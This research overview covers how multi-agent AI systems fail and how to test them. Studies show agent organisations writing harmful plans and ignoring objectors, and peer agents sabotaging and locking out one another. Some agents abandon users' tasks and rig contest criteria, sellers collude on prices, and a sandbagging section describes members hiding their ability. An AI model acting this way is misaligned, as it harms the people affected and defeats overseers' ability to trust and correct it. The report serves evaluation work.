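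Given the bank's request, for example, a single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested loans with transparent terms and lessons in managing money. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One organisation proposed using postcodes where households earn less than $45,000 to find the profitable customers, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

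Language-model graders may score plans too highly for cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked paid volunteers from an online panel to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if a company carried them out, without knowing what had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the volunteers gave plans from single agents an average of 0.72 and plans from organisations 0.38. The language models' averages for the same plans were 0.85 and 0.42. Only one volunteer rated each plan, so nobody knows how often two volunteers would have agreed, but the gap between single agents and organisations is large enough that it probably isn't an artefact of the graders.

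### How objections disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the records of the runs and found two likely causes. One was that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about, whereas a single agent always had to consider the whole problem. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to make financial projections or search the web did their part without considering them.

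In one striking run of the news task, the single agent's program marked down articles that looked like misinformation, and 20% of its 50 recommendations were fake. In the organisation, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top, and 88% of the recommendations were fake. The organisation's recommendations drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

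That ranking formula would have been sensible for a queue of articles awaiting a fact-checker, so the agent may have misunderstood what its code was for. Readers get fake news whether the cause is bad values or a misunderstanding, but the remedy differs, because better values wouldn't help an agent that has no information about what the other agents are building.

The other cause was that objections had no effect. When consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, colleagues ignored the concerns and left those agents out of later emails. A lone agent's refusal would end the project, but here it only removed one contributor. Some agents added warnings to a harmful plan instead of opposing it. In the software team, an agent that had written a more balanced ranking itself still approved a colleague's scheme that maximised misinformation. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and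 approve the work. Simple review steps didn't eliminate the problem.

The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because it comes from reading transcripts. An experiment could test the causes separately. In one version, every agent would receive the full brief, including the ethical limits. In another, any agent's objection would block the final report until somebody had answered it. If only the second version closed the gap, narrow tasks would not be the main cause.

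Each agent in the hospital network deals with whole patients, so narrow tasks are less of a concern there than ignored objections. If a hospital with a high readmission rate notices a dangerous side effect, the weighting formula gives its warning less weight before any other agent reads it.

### Newer models and other structures

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. A smaller gap could mean that the new model was more cautious everywhere, or that it specifically behaved better in groups. To separate these, they fitted the equation

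score = β₁ × *group* + β₂ × *new* + β₃ × (*group* × *new*),

plus a constant for each task. Here *group* is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and *new* is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The effect of working in a group is β₁ with the old model and β₁ + β₃ with the new one. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Effect of a group on ethics, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 | Effect of a group on business, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 |
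|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The ethics gap nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, the new model raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations equally, by 0.213, so the gap didn't change. A developer who had tested only the consultancy would have concluded that the problem was solved. Averages can also hide rare bad runs. Even with Opus 4.5, organisations produced a few plans with very low ethics scores, on requests about a car factory and an election.

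Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models did not show a general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations barely functioned. Shen and colleagues also graded GPT plans against OpenAI's published standard, and single agents did better in only some scenarios. All five models date from 2025, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

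The organisation's structure made only a small difference. The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, which had a hierarchy, a central hub, a flat structure or random connections. Those with hierarchies or hubs scored slightly lower on both ethics and business. When a larger share of the agents had not been told to ignore ethics, the ethics score rose and the business score fell.

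This is only indirect evidence about systems without a central controller, because even in a flat consultancy one agent, the communication director, wrote the final plan, and the software teams had project managers.

### Groups of peers

Anthropic tested agents with no manager in the same series of experiments that produced the clashing branch names. In one experiment, three copies of a model shared a machine, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Some locked the others out of the machine or disguised their own programs.

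Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

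The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because, in some of those runs, an agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. A tester who recorded only the ending would miss an hour of sabotage, so the conduct score should cover the whole run.

Agents can also reach a truce without obeying the people in charge. In some runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they settled it among themselves, without their users, by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned the job their users had given them. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

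A useful control would be to tell the agents about each other at the start. If this removed most of the sabotage, the cause would be that the agents misunderstood each other's motives, which a builder can easily correct.

#### Sellers that keep prices up

In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel between them, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers.

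Matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers in fierce competition would also end up charging the same price, just above the wholesale cost. Testers should therefore measure the profit margin. Anthropic regards the matching as collusion but doesn't report the margins.

Textbook theory suggests a further check. Suppose *n* sellers split a market equally at a high price that yields a total profit of π per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of π once, but then sets off a price war and earns nothing more. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, keeping the price high pays as long as

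(π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875, so collusion should become harder as more sellers join. If margins stay high even with dozens of agents, the cause is something other than patient self-interest, perhaps that copies of one model predict that they will all behave alike.

A builder can't assume that agents without a private channel won't coordinate, because public information may be enough.

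#### Liars and lone witnesses

Anthropic also tested whether agents can tell which sources to trust. One agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar, but nobody warned it that any informant might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The informants were scripts, so this tests how a single agent responds to others. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can't show how real informants would adapt.

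The opposite problem arises when one member is right and the rest are wrong. Suppose four agents must choose between two flats. All of them know that flat A is cheaper and nearer to work, but only one knows that its roof is about to collapse. Anthropic gave groups of four this kind of problem, with choices about hiring, investment and property. The shared facts favoured the worse option, and facts that only individual members knew should have changed the decision.

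Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because members didn't share what they knew or didn't argue for it against the apparent consensus.

Anthropic points out that the obvious remedies conflict, because a more sceptical agent will catch more liars but also dismiss more lone witnesses. Testers should therefore run both experiments on the same system, since a change that improves one result may worsen the other. The hospitals need both abilities, because a report that contradicts the other 999 could be an error or the first sign of a dangerous drug.

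### Conventions that nobody chose

Some group behaviour emerges only after many interactions. The naming experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) is a simple case. Most groups had 24 agents, and the names were single letters. Paired agents each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. When there were ten letters to choose from, groups on three of the four models settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

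The researchers also traced the source of the group's preference for one name. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is no significant preference. By the third meeting, the figure was 56.3%. It rose because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This imbalance makes M more common, so later agents meet it more often and have more success with it.

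A bias test that only questions fresh agents will miss bias that appears only after agents have interacted. Testers could find this bias without running a group by giving one agent many invented interaction histories and comparing its answers under each history with its answers under that history's mirror image.

A convention can also be fragile. The researchers added agents that always used the alternative letter and measured what share of the group they had to make up to convert the rest. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with.

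#### The effect of group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play the same game with pairs of words that carry social meaning. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would have missed.

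Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, but this size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a 2026 statement from City St George's, University of London, Quadir reports Baronchelli's conclusion that testers need to try a range of group sizes. For the largest groups, Flint and colleagues used simulated agents instead of live models. They recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, and gave the simulated agents those probabilities. This makes it practical to test large groups, but only on tasks simple enough to list all the histories.

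*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports experiments on groups of up to 1,000 agents running on live models. One at a time, agents saw a list of all the others' choices and then chose between two meaningless options. They had no memory and no reward for agreeing. Groups running on Llama 3 70B could reach agreement with up to about 30 agents, and groups running on GPT-4o with up to about 80. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was around 1,000, though the researchers timed only one run at that size. They didn't find a limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

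Larger groups of agents may fail to agree because the list each agent reads gets too long. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) finds that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but miss a weak one in a long list. If list length is the cause, a builder who replaced the list with a count, such as 520 to 480, might unintentionally remove this limit on group size.

#### Groups that lock themselves in

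Agreement can be harmful if it holds a group to something its members wouldn't otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent picks A is then close to

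*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent, and *h* measures the agent's own leaning towards A.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, for example, an agent picks A 69% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 4% of the time if everybody else supports B. A large group that starts evenly split will move towards A. But if more than about 72% start on B, the group settles with about 94% on B and can stay there for a very long time. With this β, a group can get stuck on B unless its agents pick A more than about 74% of the time when the group is evenly split.

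For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get trapped, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. The topic also mattered. Groups of 50 Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even from a very unfavourable start. On some other topics, temporarily adding agents that never changed their opinion could convert the group, which kept its new opinion after they left. In some cases, this took fewer than one added agent for every ten regular members.

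An assessor can estimate β and *h* by showing a single agent invented lists of its colleagues' opinions. When De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula against simulated groups, it correctly separated the pairs that stayed trapped from those that recovered. For the hospital network, testers could show an agent a patient's record and reports in which 50%, 70% or 90% of hospitals favour an inferior drug. If the agent starts recommending that drug at 70%, the network could get stuck on it.

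In these papers, "misalignment" means only that a group departs from what its members prefer, even on questions such as whether cats are better than dogs. If the members' preference is harmful, departing from it may be an improvement.

#### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the naming experiment shows emergent behaviour. Published studies of such games are probably in the models' training data, so the agents may just reproduce the known result. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

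In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that every model they asked responded as if it were playing against one partner. If agents had followed the models' recommendation to stick to their first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Memorisation also doesn't explain why small minorities could overturn a convention, or why the preferred letter varied between models.

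The reply is convincing about the group preferences but doesn't rule out some influence from training data. A bad convention does the same harm whether agents invented it or partly recalled it from their training data. The dispute matters more for predicting behaviour, because a model trained on text about naming games may behave differently in a situation that nobody has written about.

### From the laboratory to a deployed system

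These experiments show that a failure can happen and help researchers find its cause, but they do not measure how often deployed groups misbehave. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and Anthropic gave its programmers instructions that no arrangement could satisfy. To estimate how often such failures will happen, an assessor also needs to know how often real work contains these conflicts.

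In most of the groups, the agents were copies of one model and could all meet or see one another. Deployed agents will probably vary more, and each may deal with only a few others. Either difference could weaken the effects or produce new ones. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo says that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination but do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

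Laboratory runs are also short. In the earlier hospital example, popular but useless reports took eight years to gain half the weight, so a four-hour test would have found nothing. Testers can speed up the feedback in a simulation, but simulated patients get ill only in ways that its designers anticipated.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Großmann cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts about how evaluations work and found that the models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. In a group, one agent that suspects a test can also tell the others.

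The ministry could use the laboratory to make predictions and then check them in stages. Before launch, the vendor would run groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on past cases and predict how often the agents would agree, how quickly a new treatment would spread and how many warnings they would ignore. Ten real hospitals would then use the network for several months while the ministry measured the same things. If the predictions for ten hospitals were wrong, the ministry would have little reason to trust the predictions for a thousand.

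## Measuring shifts in what the group can do

A group can undergo a capability shift, a marked change in what it can do, without anyone changing its agents' instructions. This can happen when the operator adds agents, opens a channel between them, or moves some of them to a stronger model. If general ability first appears in a group, as the patchwork hypothesis proposes, it will probably arrive through shifts like these. An assessor who sees a shift needs to know which change caused it in order to decide what to limit and what to test next.

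### What to hold constant

Suppose one agent solves 30% of a company's hardest programming problems, and a group of five copies that share a message board solves 80%. If the copies fail independently, five agents that never communicate would produce at least one correct solution for 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the problems. The board may therefore have added nothing if the company can recognise a correct solution automatically.

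A compute-matched baseline guards against this mistake. It is a single agent, or a set of agents that don't communicate, with the same computing budget as the group. Each way of changing a group needs its own baseline:

| Change | What to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Adding agents | Several agents that don't communicate | One agent with the same total budget |
| Connecting agents | Agents that communicate | The same agents with the same total budget and no communication |
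| Making some members much stronger | The mixed group | The strongest member alone, with the whole group's budget |

Testers can measure the budget in money, running time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They should also report the result without matching budgets, because a group that can break into a bank is dangerous whether it relies on teamwork or on a large budget. The matched comparison helps testers judge who else could do it, because if the budget explains the result, anybody with enough money can achieve it without building the group.

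### The search for security holes

Anthropic's vulnerability search shows how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. Its 45 agents, which ran on the model Mythos Preview and shared a forum, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents on the same model, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The agents sharing a forum found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found 3.2.

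However, the independent agents were told to focus on each project's core directories, while the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of its finds were outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core. Dividing half the swarm's finds by all its tokens gives about 4.9 finds per million tokens, so the swarm may have kept some advantage in the core, but "about half" is a rough figure and 21 finds is a small number to compare with.

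Much of the threefold difference therefore came from freedom to choose where to look, which independent agents could have had too. A better baseline, which Anthropic does not report, would give 45 agents the same prompt, freedom and arbiter, and 27 million tokens, but no forum. These agents might well duplicate each other's work, as copies of one model often do, and the comparison would measure how much the forum prevents this.

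Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If all 12 shared flaws were in the core directories, and the two searches were independent and each equally likely to find any flaw there, the core would contain about 133 × 21 / 12, or roughly 230 flaws. The true number is probably higher, because both searches find the easy flaws first, which inflates the overlap. Testers who try only one arrangement of agents can miss much of what the underlying model can find.

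### Building a game together

Searching for flaws suits a swarm because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Anthropic also tried a task in which agents depended more on one another, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository.

The games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were nearly incomprehensible. Assigning roles in advance or naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

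The swarms differed more in how they worked. Agents change the shared code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into the main version. With 80 agents, swarms running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged only a small share, partly because the proposals conflicted. The share merged by these swarms fell steeply as their size grew from 10 agents to 80.

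Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflict by rarely editing each other's files. Anthropic found this by measuring how much of each agent's files other agents had written. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of their changes. An assessor who tracked only merges would have credited the other two models with teamwork they hadn't shown. Anthropic gives no result for a single agent with the same budget, so the results don't show whether 80 agents built a better game than one would have.

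### One agent against many on the same budget

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let *C* be all the information about a question, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that agents write after reading *C*. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence. They compared one agent with five group designs under the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. With a cap of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29% and debating agents 37%. At 1,000 tokens, single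 agents averaged 42% and debating agents 39%. At 10,000, both averaged about 42%.

The theory assumes that one agent can take in all the information and use it well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents did better than one agent. The assumption also fails for the hospital network, where no agent sees every hospital's records, so the network could outperform any single agent.

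Their experiment also shows that two systems under the same token cap can use different amounts. Under the 1,000-token cap, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote about 260 thinking tokens per question and the chain of agents wrote about 530. The single agent still did better here, but if a group won under the same cap, the extra thinking might be the reason. Testers should report the number of tokens each side used as well as the cap.

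Results on longer tasks are mixed. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares three ways of using 12 agent-hours on a machine-learning problem. One agent working for 12 hours averaged 52.7 points. Two communicating agents working for 6 hours averaged 57.4, and the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6. Communication added nothing to the gain from running a second agent. At 120 agent-hours, communicating teams led 75.5 to 71.4, but this result comes from only ten team runs, and a fitted curve puts them slightly behind.

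*AgentRadio* (2026) reports a much larger gain from communication, using a tool that keeps agents aware of each other's work during long tasks. Four agents on Claude Opus 4.6 solved 62.1% of the tasks at $19.45 per task. The best of six independent runs solved 37.9% at $17.76 per task, and a single run solved about 32%. Extra budget explains about 6 points of the gain and coordination about 24. The tool's developers ran this comparison, so an outside replication would be valuable. A single agent on the newer Opus 4.8 solved 57.2%, which suggests that one model upgrade can change a system's abilities about as much as connecting its agents.

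*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) found that communication helps only if each agent has a large enough budget. The researchers used two games in which they already knew communication helped. In one, teams of five communicating agents finished the last level in 65% of trials. The best of five independent agents never got past the early levels, and neither did most single agents with five times the usual number of actions. When the researchers cut each team member's budget to a fifth, giving the whole team one agent's normal budget, the team failed after the first level and did worse than the single agent.

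One possible explanation for these results is that communication is useful when one agent's discovery saves the others work, and agents with very small budgets don't discover anything. An assessor should therefore compare arrangements at several budgets, since a group that looks harmless at a low budget may overtake a single agent at a higher one.

### Which tasks suit a group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared agent system structures across six kinds of task. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic.

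Most groups had three working agents. In independent groups, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In centralised groups, an orchestrator directed the others, and in decentralised groups, the agents debated as peers. The table shows how each structure changed the success rate relative to a single agent's, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as +25%.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
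|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news, but the steps in a planning task have to happen in order. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. A centralised group sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, while a third did the only necessary work. Hybrid groups, which combined an orchestrator with some contact between peers, also performed 39% worse on planning.

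Decentralised groups completed 34.7% of web browsing tasks, compared with 31.8% for single agents, a relative gain of 9.2%. Extra work may explain part of even this small gain. Kim and colleagues describe the total reasoning budget as equal, but single agents averaged 7.2 turns and decentralised groups 26.1. They also report 68 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 24 for decentralised groups. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the groups must have used more tokens. The losses on planning are more convincing because the groups did worse despite taking more turns.

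The independent groups are also a weak baseline for measuring the value of communication. Their answers were joined without voting or checking, whereas a sensible builder would at least take a majority vote. The gap between the independent and debating groups therefore combines the effects of communicating and of choosing an answer properly.

#### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that an independent group gets 17 times as many tasks wrong.

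The ratio of failed tasks is much smaller, roughly 1.1 to 1.3 according to Kim and colleagues. Averaged over all six kinds of task, independent groups failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Decentralised groups failed slightly less often than single agents. The larger figures also didn't help predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the groups.

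The study's best-supported finding is that groups help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Two sets of tasks don't fit this pattern. On the office tasks, debate improved on a single-agent baseline of 63%. On command-line computer administration, a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, but adding an orchestrator made the result 19% worse. An assessor can therefore use the 45% figure to decide what to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

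### Thresholds in group size

Adding agents can improve a group's performance up to a point and then reduce it. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents. Performance peaked at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and at a smaller size for decentralised groups using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of turns grew roughly as the size of the group to the power 1.7, so doubling a group more than tripled its turns. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, groups larger than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. But their tasks used only a few thousand tokens each, far fewer than a swarm with 27 million tokens has available.

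Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, explain how a threshold can be sharp. Picture a hierarchy in which each agent takes the majority view of three agents below it and passes it up. The agents at the bottom answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability (1 + μ)/2, where μ is a small edge over guessing. A majority of three independent answers has an edge of about 1.5μ. But suppose the three answers coincide with probability *r*, in which case the majority adds nothing, and that garbled messages multiply the edge by γ, a number below 1. Each layer then multiplies the edge by about:

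α = γ × [*r* + 1.5 × (1 − *r*)]

With *r* = 0.4 and γ = 0.80, α is 1.04 and the edge grows with every layer. If a small loss in message quality lowers γ to 0.75, α falls to 0.975, and a tall enough hierarchy does no better than guessing.

Even the growing hierarchy may be a poor use of the budget. Each new layer triples the number of agents at the bottom but improves the edge by only 4%, so a single agent that gains more than 4% from a tripled budget would do better. Liu and colleagues tested their thresholds only in simulations that follow the model's assumptions, so the thresholds may be less sharp for real agents.

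#### Limits that disappear

A threshold measured on one model may not exist for another. In earlier experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of GPT-4o agents stopped reaching agreement above about 80 agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* repeats the measurement and finds no limit for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model. GPT-4o still had a limit, but it disappeared when the prompt stated how many agents supported each option.

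The two studies also define agreement differently. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* requires only that a large group lean clearly to one side, which happens when β, the strength of the majority's pull on an agent, is above 1. De Marzo and colleagues require everyone to agree within a reasonable time, which takes a β above about (ln *N*)/2 in a group of *N* agents. For the DeepSeek model, β stays near 1.9 at every group size, so its groups meet the first criterion at any size, with about 97% of agents on the same side, but meet the second only up to about 45 agents. For most safety purposes 97% is enough agreement, so an assessor who relied on the stricter definition would underestimate what the group can do.

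### When some members are much stronger

Suppose nine agents vote on a diagnosis. Eight are right 60% of the time, one is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. With equal votes, the majority is right about 81% of the time, which is worse than the best agent alone. The ideal weights are proportional to ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is an agent's accuracy. With these weights, the strong agent's vote decides the diagnosis unless all eight others vote against it, and the group is right about 95% of the time, roughly the same as the strong agent alone.

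The same weights can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar cases. If the strong agent is right only half the time about a rare disease, a group that keeps the weights it learned on common diseases is right about 51% of the time, compared with 71% under equal votes. A feedback signal therefore has to show both which member is strongest and on which kinds of cases that member is reliable.

#### Finding and using the expert

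Groups whose members only talk to each other tend to underuse their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by usefulness in survival exercises. One agent in each team received the experts' reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the teams had 56% more error on the shipwreck exercise than the informed agent did alone. Telling the team which member was the expert didn't help.

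The transcripts suggest why. In an exercise set on the moon, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid but proposed raising the unit to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and the loss grew as teams went from two agents to eight. Compromising also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the ranking. These exercises used small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

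Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams that included stronger models, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who was strongest on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
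| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% is the ordinary team's shortfall from the last column, which no real group could reach without knowing the answers. Compared with the best single model, ordinary teams lost at most two points on four of the benchmarks but more than ten on MATH-500. Teams told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The researchers identified that member by checking the answers, so a deployed group would need another way to find it.

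Groups of peers may also work fairly well with a weaker member. Kim and colleagues found that three debating GPT-5 agents solved 50% of web-browsing tasks, while two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano solved 56%. With 100 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the weaker member clearly didn't ruin the group's performance. By contrast, centralised groups that mixed strong and weak models scored on average about 13 points lower than groups that used only the stronger model.

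None of these groups had a lasting feedback signal, such as a reputation that builds up over many tasks. The hospital network has one, but its formula is slow to shift weight to a strong member. If one hospital installs a much better model and its readmission rate falls from 15% to 12%, its share of the total weight rises only from 0.1% to about 0.125%. The formula can also give a hospital far too much weight. A small hospital that sends home 20 patients a month, with a true readmission rate of 15%, has a 4% chance of recording no readmissions at all, which would make its weight one divided by zero.

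#### Members that hide their ability

An agent can also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Whether the feedback encourages this depends on what happens after a good result. Suppose an agent can solve 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. The system gives hard tasks to any agent that solves more than 80% of its easy ones, and it gives the same reward for every success. An agent that does its best is soon moved to hard tasks and earns 60% of the maximum reward, while one that deliberately solves only 79% of its easy tasks keeps getting easy tasks and earns 79%. A larger reward for hard tasks would remove this incentive if it made up for the lower success rate.

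Pappu and colleagues didn't test an agent that hid its ability, and their results can't show whether a group would notice. An experiment could use eight copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, whose true ability the testers measure beforehand. The agents would work through several hundred tasks under a feedback rule such as reputation or payment, in four versions:

- **Open:** the strong agent does its best. If its influence rises to match its accuracy, the feedback can find it.
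- **Misplaced trust:** once the strong agent has a good record, the tasks move to a subject it knows poorly. The testers count how many of its errors the group adopts, and how long its influence takes to fall.
- **Instructed hiding:** the strong agent has orders to perform like the others. The testers check whether the group or its monitors notice.
- **Learned hiding:** the strong agent has no such orders but learns from its rewards. If it starts to underperform when good results bring harder work, and not when the pay reflects difficulty, the feedback rule is causing the concealment.

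In each version, the testers should also periodically test the strong agent alone, outside the group, with a reward for its best work. A gap between scores of 60% and 90% is easy to detect with 100 tasks. Getting the agent to try is harder, because an agent that hides its ability in the group may also hide it in the test. Testers could partly check for this by training a copy on a few correct solutions and seeing whether its score rises more than learning from those examples could explain.

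### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to a particular set of agents, links and models. The operator should decide in advance which changes require a new test, such as any new model or communication channel, a doubling in the number of agents, or a change in how agents see each other's work. The last of these is easy to overlook, but a simple count of opinions was enough to remove GPT-4o's limit. The test could then go as follows:

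1. **Fix the tasks.** Include abilities that nobody wants the group to have as well as useful ones, and keep some tasks secret so that agents can't learn them. In the hospital network, an unwanted ability would be working out who a patient is by combining reports from several hospitals.
2. **Run the baselines.** Test one agent, several agents without communication, and the connected group, at the same total budget. Repeat at a budget several times larger, because some gains appear only when each agent has enough to work with.
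3. **Change one thing at a time.** For new members, test sizes below and above the planned one. For a new channel, run the same agents with it on and off. For a new model, repeat all the baselines, because the upgrade may change the value of communication as well as each agent's own ability.
4. **Test the transition.** If an upgrade will reach hospitals gradually, test groups in which 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of agents have the new model. A mixed group may do things that neither the old nor the new one does.
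5. **Do enough runs.** Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs of each arrangement, for the usual 80% chance of noticing it. If the whole network is too expensive to run that often, testers can run smaller groups more often and the full network a few times.
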